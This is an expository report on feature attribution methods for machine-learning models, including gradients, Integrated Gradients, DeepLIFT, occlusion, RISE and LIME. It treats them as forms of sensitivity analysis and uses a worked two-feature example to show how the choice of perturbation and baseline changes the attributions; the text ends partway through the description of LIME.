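# Sensitivity analysis in feature attribution, and the problem of choosing the perturbation

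## What is sensitivity analysis, and how does it explain a prediction?

Feature attribution techniques explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. The model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a number, such as the estimated probability that a loan applicant will default, or the score an image classifier gives to the label "dog". The input has features $x_1, \dots, x_p$, such as the applicant's income, age and debts, or the individual pixels of the image. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, representing how much each feature mattered to the output for that input. Developers use attributions to debug models, look for bias and, as *VARSHAP* (2025) notes, check a model's behaviour against expert knowledge of the domain.

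*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes feature attribution as splitting one prediction into per-feature contributions, and distinguishes it from explanations based on similar examples, rules or counterfactuals. The survey also separates attribution from causal analysis, which concerns how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature in the world. For instance, raising an applicant's income would probably raise her savings too, and the model may use both.

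To say that a feature mattered to a prediction, we have to specify a comparison. The usual approach is to change the feature, run the model again and record how much the output changes, which is the model's sensitivity to that feature. This method is called sensitivity analysis, and engineers and environmental scientists have used it to study their own models since the 1970s and 1980s.

### Sensitivity analysis in engineering and environmental modelling

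The models in these fields are mostly simulations, such as those of a river catchment, an aircraft wing or a metal under load. Their inputs are quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the permeability of a soil. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how to divide the uncertainty in a model's output among its uncertain inputs. A typical finding is that one input accounts for 70% of the variation in the output. The analyst then knows to measure that input more carefully, and can fix any input that accounts for almost none of the variation at a convenient value.

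The simplest tool is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at a chosen point, which is the rate at which the output changes for an infinitesimal change in input $i$. It describes the model only at that point, unless the model is linear, in which case the derivative is the same everywhere.

One-at-a-time analysis takes larger steps. The analyst sets every input to a nominal value, then records the effect of moving each one to its minimum and maximum while the others stay at their nominal values. Saltelli and colleagues criticise this practice for nonlinear models because it explores too little of the input space. If the inputs range over a cube, moving them one at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, and every point tested lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube's volume with three inputs but only 0.25% with ten. The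 method therefore misses interactions, where changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of the two separate changes. In a review of 280 highly cited papers, the same group found that around a third still relied on one-at-a-time changes, while fewer than one in ten had a clearly linear model.

Morris screening, named after the statistician Max Morris, changes one input at a time and repeats this from many random starting points. An input's average effect measures its overall influence, and the spread of its effects is large when the input interacts with others or acts nonlinearly.

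Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', let all the inputs vary at once. Let $X$ be an input drawn at random from a probability distribution that the analyst has specified. The first-order Sobol' index of input $i$ is the share of the output's variance that this input accounts for by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}$$

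To calculate the numerator, we fix $X_i$ at one value, average the output over all the other inputs, and then measure how much that average varies as $X_i$ varies over its own distribution. The total index also includes every interaction involving $X_i$.

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, applied these methods at Los Alamos National Laboratory to a model of material strength with ten uncertain parameters. Parameter 6 alone accounted for about 70% of the variance in the predicted stress, parameter 3 for about 10%, parameter 7 for about 5%, and an interaction between parameters 3 and 6 for another 6%. Morris screening identified the same three parameters after only 44 runs of the model. But parameters 3 and 7 changed places in the ranking when Francom and Nachtsheim used an index based on the output's whole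 distribution rather than just its variance. The importance ranking therefore depends partly on which summary of the output the analyst chooses, even when the model and the input distributions stay the same.

A single index also does not show whether the output rises steadily with an input, follows a curve, or changes only past some threshold, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) point out in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*. Designers usually need to know that before they can trade one quantity against another.

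### Where the range comes from

Computing a Sobol' index requires first specifying how each input varies. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, divide global sensitivity analysis into three steps: define a probability distribution for the inputs, run the model on samples from it, and compute statistics from the runs. They observe that most research concerns the second and third steps and leaves the first to the user.

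The first step, choosing the input distributions, can determine the result. For example, if a model $f = a + b$ adds two independent inputs that each range uniformly from 0 to 1, each input accounts for half of the variance. If $b$ instead ranges uniformly from 0 to 2, its variance quadruples, and the shares become 20% for $a$ and 80% for $b$, although the model is unchanged and both derivatives are still 1. Hart and Gremaud cite earlier work in which a change in the input distributions reordered the indices of a real model. To address this, they look for the small distortion of the stated distribution that shifts the indices most, and recompute the indices by reweighting runs that the analyst already has. Saltelli and colleagues also worry that modellers may adjust the input ranges until the output looks acceptable.

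Classical sensitivity analysis therefore also faces the problem of choosing the perturbation, but its choices can be right or wrong. The range for a soil's permeability, for example, is supposed to represent what hydrologists do not know, and a colleague who finds it too wide can produce measurements. *Towards uncertainty quantification of a model for cancer-on-chip experiments* (2026) is typical of good practice. It states a range for each parameter, varies the parameters one at a time with the others at the midpoints of their ranges, and then computes both Sobol' and Morris indices to see whether they agree.

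An attribution for one prediction usually starts without any such range. The bank knows the applicant's income, so there is no uncertainty about it to divide up. To find out how much the income mattered, the analyst must still run the model with a different income, and neither the form nor the model determines which one. A pixel has a technical range, from black to white, but that range doesn't reflect uncertainty about what the photograph shows. In practice, the replacement values tend to come from the data. According to *VARSHAP*, methods such as SHAP (a widely used technique that borrows a rule from game theory) typically imitate the absence of a feature by drawing values from that feature's distribution over the entire dataset. They therefore compare an applicant with an unusually high income to everyone in the dataset, rather than to people in roughly her position. Either comparison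 might be sensible, but neither measures uncertainty about this applicant.

Taking a derivative still means choosing a perturbation, in this case an infinitesimal one. Francom and Nachtsheim note that local methods, which study one location in the input space, do not need a probability distribution, and this is part of the appeal of using gradients as attributions. But an analyst generally cannot work out from the slope what a large change in income would have done.

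### Is explaining a prediction a form of sensitivity analysis?

*Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case that interpretations of machine-learning models are sensitivity analysis under another name. It also argues that machine-learning researchers have reinvented tools without crediting the older field. It is a position paper, supported by formal comparison and history rather than experiments. For example, the decomposition behind Sobol' indices goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Machine-learning researchers later redeveloped the approach as "partial dependence", the average prediction as a function of one feature.

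The formal part of the paper treats an explanation as a function of the model, the settings of the explanation method, and the data on which the method queries the model. The settings include how the method selects or alters feature values. This is useful because it correctly treats the choice of perturbation as separate from the model. Changing only the settings, while keeping the model and the applicant fixed, can produce a different explanation, and the same tools can be used to study how much it changes.

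A formula that both fields use, the Shapley value, gives the thesis some support. This rule from game theory, which underlies SHAP, credits each player with an average of what that player adds to every possible team. Francom and Nachtsheim show that if the worth of a team of inputs is the output variance those inputs explain, the rule yields a global sensitivity index. If the worth is instead the expected output given the values those inputs take at one particular $x$, the rule yields SHAP. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) also notes that machine-learning explanations use indices similar to sensitivity indices. The tool presented in Schuler's *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) classifies LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP as local sensitivity analysis, and Sobol' indices as global.

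Newer explanation methods and classical global sensitivity analysis are related, but their results are not interchangeable. Schuler trained a model to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. LIME's explanations for two individual passengers ranked passenger class and sex highest, whereas the Sobol' indices ranked class, age, and the number of siblings or spouses aboard highest and gave sex a smaller role. The two calculations concern different inputs and vary them differently, so they need not agree. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) recommends using the newer methods alongside classical global analysis rather than in place of it, because they answer different questions.

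Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge that some conceivable interpretations may fall outside the thesis. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) proposes one that does. It scores a feature by how well the feature helps to predict the output, not by how the output responds to a change. The paper claims that this is the only local explanation method of its kind. It is making that claim about its own method, and its list of other methods is not exhaustive, but the claim does imply that it found every other method it considered to rely on sensitivity.

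How far feature attribution counts as sensitivity analysis depends on the definition. Scholbeck and colleagues define sensitivity analysis broadly, as the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, and most attribution methods plainly qualify. Saltelli and colleagues define it more strictly, as a way of dividing up uncertainty. An attribution for one known input uses the same methods, but it lacks the uncertainty that gives their results the usual meaning. The stricter definition seems more informative here because it shows that an attribution needs a substitute for that uncertainty.

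Scholbeck and colleagues also identify a problem that is more serious in machine learning than in engineering. A simulation built on physical laws can reasonably be run on almost any combination of inputs. A trained model has been fitted only to the combinations in its training data, and when features depend on one another, large regions of the input space contain no data. Altering an input can move it into one of these regions, making it out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. The model's output there may not correspond to anything real. Scholbeck and colleagues see some justification for treating that output as an accurate record of what the model does, but they doubt the value of explaining a model where it no longer describes any real phenomenon. For some methods, they suggest that analysts measure only where training data are dense.

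### The vocabulary, and a small example

A *perturbation* is a specified change to the input, after which the analyst queries the model again. It can be an infinitesimal step or the outright replacement of a feature. The *perturbation distribution* is the rule for which perturbations to make and how often, or with what weight. The altered inputs it generates around $x$ form the *neighbourhood* of $x$, which need not be small or contain realistic cases. A *baseline* is the value or input that represents a feature's absence, such as zero, the dataset average, or a blurred copy of the image. Sensitivity analysts instead use "baseline" for the nominal point from which they start changing the inputs. In attribution, the starting point is $x$, and the perturbation moves the input toward the baseline.

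The word "sensitivity" itself needs more care:

- In economics and finance a "sensitivity analysis" is often a check on whether a conclusion survives other modelling choices, which Saltelli and colleagues would call uncertainty analysis.
- In causal inference the same phrase commonly refers to how well a finding would stand up to confounding factors that nobody measured.
- Sensitivity(a) and Sensitivity-n are formal conditions that an attribution method may or may not satisfy.
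- The sensitivity of an explanation is how much the attribution itself changes, for instance after a slight change to the input.

A model with two features is enough to show why the choice of perturbation matters:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

The output rises with $x_1$ until $x_1$ reaches 1, after which increasing $x_1$ has no effect. It rises with $x_2$ without limit, at half the initial rate for $x_1$. At the input $x = (2, 1)$, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so $f = 1.5$. The model has no noise or hidden structure. Which feature mattered more to the output of 1.5?

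## How do gradient methods measure the effect of a feature?

Three of the four standard gradient methods rank $x_2$ first in the example above, and the fourth ranks $x_1$ first. All four use the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. For a neural network, backpropagation computes these derivatives for every feature at once by applying the chain rule backward from the output to the input. The methods differ in where they evaluate the derivative and whether they multiply it by a distance.

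### The plain gradient

The simplest attribution is the derivative itself, at the input being explained:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient methods change feature $i$ by an infinitesimal amount and measure the rate at which the output changes, in units of output per unit of the feature.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of a class probability to measure a feature's effect. One of their models separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. Petal size mattered most for both, but in opposite directions, because one species has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones. A ranking of features for the whole dataset would not have shown this difference. Their classifier jumped from one label to another and had no useful derivative, so they fitted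 a smooth approximation to it and differentiated that.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but its gradient at a given image gives the weights of the best linear approximation near that image. If the derivative for a pixel is large, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. They take the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, keep the largest value across the three colour channels.

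To show that these maps carry information, Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a public competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, without object positions. The winner, which was not limited to image labels in training, had an error rate of 29.9%. But the result shows only that large derivatives tend to fall on the object, not how much each pixel contributed to the score.

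Because the gradient is a rate, its size depends on the units of the feature. If a bank records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the derivative for income becomes a thousand times larger, and income may overtake age when features are ranked by gradient size, even though the model's predictions haven't changed. Pixels share one scale, so the problem is less noticeable with images.

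In the two-feature example, the gradient at $(2, 1)$ is $(0, 0.5)$.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each derivative by the value of the feature turns the rate into an amount of output:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret this product as an estimate of how much the output would change if the feature were zero. The perturbation therefore consists of replacing the feature with zero, and zero is a baseline even though the user never specified it. The method takes the slope at $x$ and assumes that it stays constant between $x$ and zero, rather than running the model at zero.

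Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show why the unit matters with a model of two investments. The capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so an extra dollar would return much more in the second investment. Gradient times input is $(105{,}000,\ 10{,}000)$, so most of the final capital came from the first. The model is linear and both calculations are exact, yet they rank the investments in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution and gradient times input a "global" one. Both concern a single prediction, unlike global sensitivity analysis in engineering.

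Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the image can hide pixels that matter. If black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly, because every pixel in the ball is multiplied by zero. The multiplication also makes the map look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph rather than from the model. Changing dollars to thousands of dollars no longer affects the result, because the changes in the gradient and the input cancel, but changing a temperature from Celsius to Kelvin does, because it moves the implicit zero.

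The assumption of a constant slope can also fail badly. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1. Gradient times input therefore credits the feature with 10.1, but setting the feature to zero would lower the output by only 0.1.

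For the two-feature example, gradient times input is $(2 \times 0,\ 1 \times 0.5) = (0, 0.5)$. The numbers match the gradient because $x_2 = 1$, but 0.5 is now an amount of output, and it is exactly how much the output would fall if $x_2$ were set to zero. The value of 0 for $x_1$ is wrong, since setting $x_1$ to zero would lower the output by 1.

### Saturation

The error for $x_1$ has a name. A feature saturates the model when it has already had its effect and moving it a little further changes nothing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one feature and one ReLU:

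$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function equals $\min(x, 1)$, the first term of the two-feature example. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, although the output is higher there than at $x = 0$.

Baehrens and colleagues had already noted that their explanation becomes a vector of zeros wherever the class probability is flat. This is not rare, because when a classifier is almost certain of a label, its probability has little room to rise. The gradient can therefore be tiny for the predictions that look most decisive. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of the gates that control what a recurrent network stores. These gates have almost no gradient at high or low inputs, even though such inputs can be very significant.

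Sundararajan and colleagues turn the complaint into an axiom, Sensitivity(a). It requires an attribution method to give a feature a non-zero attribution whenever an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and the model's outputs for them differ. The gradient violates this axiom at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the attribution is for. The axiom concerns a comparison with a baseline, which the plain gradient does not make. Zero is the correct rate of change, because nudging $x$ up or down from 2 has no effect. Ancona and colleagues consider local attributions suitable for learning how to change an input to get a different output, and global ones for learning what a feature contributed. They think people usually want an explanation to tell them what a feature contributed. If so, saturation is a serious problem for anyone who reads a gradient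 map as a list of contributions, but not for someone looking for the smallest change that would alter the decision.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad addresses a different weakness, which is that gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled, with high values on pixels that seem unrelated to the object. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied sharply. The gradient for one image may therefore be a poor guide to the model's behaviour on almost identical images.

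Their remedy is to add random noise to the input, compute the gradient, and average over many repetitions:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is a draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, added to all the features at once. The method still takes infinitesimal steps, so the result is a rate, but the steps start from points scattered around $x$ rather than from $x$ alone.

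*Local Additive Feature Attribution* interprets SmoothGrad's average as the gradient of a smoothed version of the model the user wanted to explain. The smoothed model's output at $x$ is the mean of $f$ over the noisy copies, and with enough samples, SmoothGrad's average equals its exact gradient. This holds only if the derivatives keep their signs. Some versions average absolute values instead, which stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling, so the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

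In the example, let $\sigma = 1$. The slope in $x_1$ is 1 wherever $x_1$ is below 1, and 0 above that. A noisy copy of $x_1 = 2$ falls below 1 when the noise is less than $-1$, which happens about 16% of the time. The slope in $x_2$ is 0.5 everywhere. SmoothGrad therefore gives about $(0.16, 0.5)$. The first feature now gets a noticeable score, but only because this noise is wide enough to reach the sloping part of the function.

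The evidence for SmoothGrad in the original paper is visual. Smilkov and colleagues found that maps looked best with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and improved little beyond 50 samples. Across 200 images, they judged the maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge that they had no correct answer to compare the maps with. They also acknowledge that the speckles might be accurate, since a network could depend on pixels scattered across the image, in which case a cleaner map would be a worse explanation.

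### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The user picks a baseline $x'$, and the method computes

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to $x$, with all features changing together. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ along that line. Multiplying it by the feature's total change gives the change in output attributed to that feature.

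Averaging the slope along the line fixes the saturation problem because the line passes through the region where the feature still affects the output. In the example, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the path is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope in $x_1$ is 1 for the first half of the path, until $x_1$ reaches 1, and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and $x_1$ changes by 2, so its attribution is 1. The slope in $x_2$ is 0.5 throughout and $x_2$ changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $(1, 0.5)$, which reverses the ranking of the two features.

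| Method | How the input varies | Unit | Attribution at $(2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Infinitesimal step from $x$ | Output per unit of feature | $(0,\ 0.5)$ |
| Gradient times input | Replacement by zero, estimated from the slope at $x$ | Output | $(0,\ 0.5)$ |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | Infinitesimal steps from noisy copies of $x$ | Output per unit of feature | $(0.16,\ 0.5)$ |
| Integrated Gradients, $x' = (0, 0)$ | Straight line from the baseline to $x$ | Output | $(1,\ 0.5)$ |

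Both rankings describe this model correctly. Increasing $x_2$ raises the output above 1.5, while increasing $x_1$ has no effect. But $x_1$ accounts for two thirds of the output's rise from 0 to 1.5.

The two attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to 1.5, the full difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it holds in general. To prove it, let $g(\alpha) = f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$ be the output along the path. Then the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus give

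$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i},$$

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The function may have kinks, as ReLU networks do, as long as the path crosses them rather than running along them. Completeness also guarantees Sensitivity(a). If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, the other features don't change along the path and get zero attribution, so the whole difference in output is attributed to the feature that changed.

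Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. Users can check the approximation using completeness. With $m = 5$ in the example, two of the five points fall where the slope for $x_1$ is not zero, so its attribution comes out as 0.8. The total is then 1.3 instead of 1.5, which shows that five points are too few. With a zero baseline and a single point, placed at $x$ itself, the calculation is gradient times input.

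Integrated Gradients also handles features that duplicate each other. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, with both features equal to 1. Setting either feature to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other keeps the sum at 1, and the gradient at this input is zero for both. Along the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the gradient for each feature is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each feature receives 0.5.

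One application in the original paper suggests that the method can find real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and noticed that several atoms had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which made the network treat atoms of the same type, with the same number of each kind of bond, as interchangeable. This is good evidence partly because it depends little on the baseline, since any baseline that treated those atoms alike would have given them equal attributions.

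### The cost of the repair

To use the plain gradient, an analyst needs only the model and the input. Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline and a path.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives the model a score close to zero. For images they use a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros for each word, though they acknowledge that the zero vectors are not a valid input to a text model. They also warn that a score of zero is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. Attributions relative to that photograph would partly reflect the microscope. Choosing a baseline therefore requires judgement, and a different choice can change the attributions.

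Completeness doesn't determine the path either. It holds for any smooth path between the same two endpoints, but different paths can divide the total differently among the features. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, the straight path gives each feature 0.5. If $x_1$ instead goes from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ changes, the output stays at zero until $x_2$ starts to increase, so $x_2$ receives the full attribution of 1. The path makes no difference in the report's running example, because each term depends on only one feature.

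The argument for the straight line is symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the model, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they should get equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every model. They concede that averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. One such average is the Shapley value, which here means switching the features from baseline to input one at a time and averaging each feature's effect on the output over every order. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input $(1, 3)$ and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the entire output of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective. That seems right, so the axioms narrow the choice of method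 but don't determine it.

### Passing a score back through the network

Two related methods avoid the integral by working on the network's internal units. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through the network. In the basic rule, each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the constraint that the relevances in every layer must sum to the output score.

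Shrikumar et al. and Ancona et al. both show that LRP's basic rule, though constructed differently, reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network. It therefore has the same saturation problem. If a network computes the running example as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$, the ReLU is inactive at $(2, 1)$, so $x_1$ gets 0, $x_2$ gets 0.5, and the remaining 1 goes to the constant term. The equivalence need not hold for LRP's other rules.

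Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT passes back a difference instead of a score. It runs the network on both the input and a baseline (called the reference input) and records how much each unit changes. Its simplest form, the Rescale rule, then replaces each nonlinear unit's derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the running example, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to $-1$ and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, whereas the derivative is 0, so $x_1$ receives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the same as from Integrated Gradients.

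DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, and Ancona and colleagues found that its attributions usually correlate very closely with those of Integrated Gradients. The two methods' attributions diverged in networks that multiply features together, where DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can also violate completeness.

A further objection comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. The chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite changes, so DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Their example consists of

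$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

which have the same output for every input. At $(3, 1)$, with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. The Rescale rule gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the first network and $(2, -1)$ for the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the Rescale rule as unaffected by such differences in wiring, but this example shows otherwise. A DeepLIFT attribution can therefore depend on how the developers happened to build the network, as well as on the reference they chose.

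## How do perturbation methods measure the effect of a feature?

A perturbation method changes one or more input features, runs the model again and compares the outputs. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it also works on models without useful derivatives, such as decision trees. Two networks that compute the same function get the same attribution, apart from random differences from sampling. The main drawback is the computation required, because some of these methods run the model thousands of times to explain one prediction.

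Most models can't run with a feature missing, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. A credit model trained on income, age and debts needs all three numbers, so an analyst can't measure what income contributed by deleting it. Perturbation methods therefore put something else in the missing feature's place. The main alternative is to train a separate model for each subset of the features, which takes 1,024 models for ten features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that the predictions for the smaller subsets then don't come from the model the analyst wanted to explain.

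Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ keep their values and all the others take a replacement value. If the replacement is zero, the running example $f = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ has four such outputs:

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0.5, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1.5$$

The methods in this section differ mainly in which of these outputs they use and how they combine them. Using a replacement value other than zero could change the first three outputs but not the fourth.

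### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, and leaves the rest alone. The attribution is the resulting drop in the output:

$$\phi_i = v(\{1, \dots, p\}) - v(\{1, \dots, p\} \setminus \{i\})$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and described it as a sensitivity analysis. To find out whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings, they moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

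Zeiler and Fergus also compared these results with the strongest feature map in the network's last convolutional layer. A feature map is a grid of internal units that respond to one kind of pattern. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded most to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong internal activity is therefore not a reliable guide to what affects the output.

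The user has to choose the size of the patch. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a gradient-based method for image classifiers, tested patches from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and chose 35 by 35 based on the map's appearance, as a compromise between sharp and smooth. It also found regions where covering the image raised the score, perhaps because those regions contained evidence for a competing label.

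In the running example, replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, and replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers it from 1.5 to 1. Occlusion therefore gives $(1, 0.5)$, the same as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Unlike gradient times input, occlusion runs the model with each feature set to zero in turn.

### Why removing one feature at a time can fail

Occlusion can miss features that duplicate each other. Take the network from the discussion of Integrated Gradients,

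$$g(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1),$$

at the input $(1, 1)$. Replacing either feature with zero leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives $(0, 0)$. But replacing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature hides the effect of removing the other, and a method that removes only one at a time never runs the input that would reveal this.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who has either a recent default or very high debts, and an applicant has both. Occlusion assigns zero to each, because removing either one alone would not change the refusal. The zeros are useful if she wants to know whether clearing her debts alone would get her the loan, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither feature had anything to do with the refusal.

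The opposite error occurs when features affect the output only in combination. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, replacing either feature with zero removes the entire output of 1, so occlusion gives an attribution of 1 to each feature, and the attributions add up to twice the output.

Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can also give near-zero attributions to correlated features that matter as a group. When the method replaces a feature with a fixed value such as zero, this happens only if the model treats the correlated features as substitutes. Correlation alone is enough when the method predicts the missing value from the remaining features, because a good prediction restores most of what the method removed.

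### RISE

To detect redundancy, a method has to change several features together. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this for images with random masks. They darken a random selection of regions, record the classifier's score for the label, and repeat. A pixel's attribution is the average score over the masks that keep it:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\big]$$

Here $M$ is a random mask with one entry per pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its entry, so an entry of 1 keeps the pixel and an entry of 0 turns it black.

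To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it to the size of the image with smooth transitions between cells, and shift it by a random amount. The smooth transitions leave many pixels partly dimmed. The researchers do not mask pixels independently because tiny changes scattered across an image can affect a classifier's score in unrepresentative ways, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. In one photograph of sheep that the classifier partly labelled "cow", the resulting map placed the evidence for "cow" on a black sheep. The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

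Researchers still use the method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE, with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, as a control for judging methods that rely on a network's internals.

RISE attributions are harder to interpret than the other numbers in this section because they are averages rather than differences. If each mask keeps each feature with probability one half, $x_1$ in the running example gets the average of $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$, which is 1.25, and $x_2$ gets 1. A third feature that the model ignored would get 0.75, the average output over all the masks. The ranking is informative, but a positive RISE score doesn't show that a feature had any effect. Subtracting the average over the masks that remove the feature would give an ignored feature a score of zero, and gives $(1, 0.5)$ here. Covert and colleagues identify that difference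 as the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple model to the outputs at many altered inputs and uses the simple model's coefficients as the attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the method, which has four steps:

1. Represent the input as a list of on/off switches. For text, each switch stands for a word that is present or absent. For an image, it stands for a superpixel, which is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels that is either intact or grey. All the switches are on for the input being explained.
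2. Turn off random selections of switches. LIME first draws how many switches to keep on, then which ones.
3. Convert each list of switches back into a full input and run the model on it.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these outputs from the switches, giving more weight to the altered inputs that are closer to the original.

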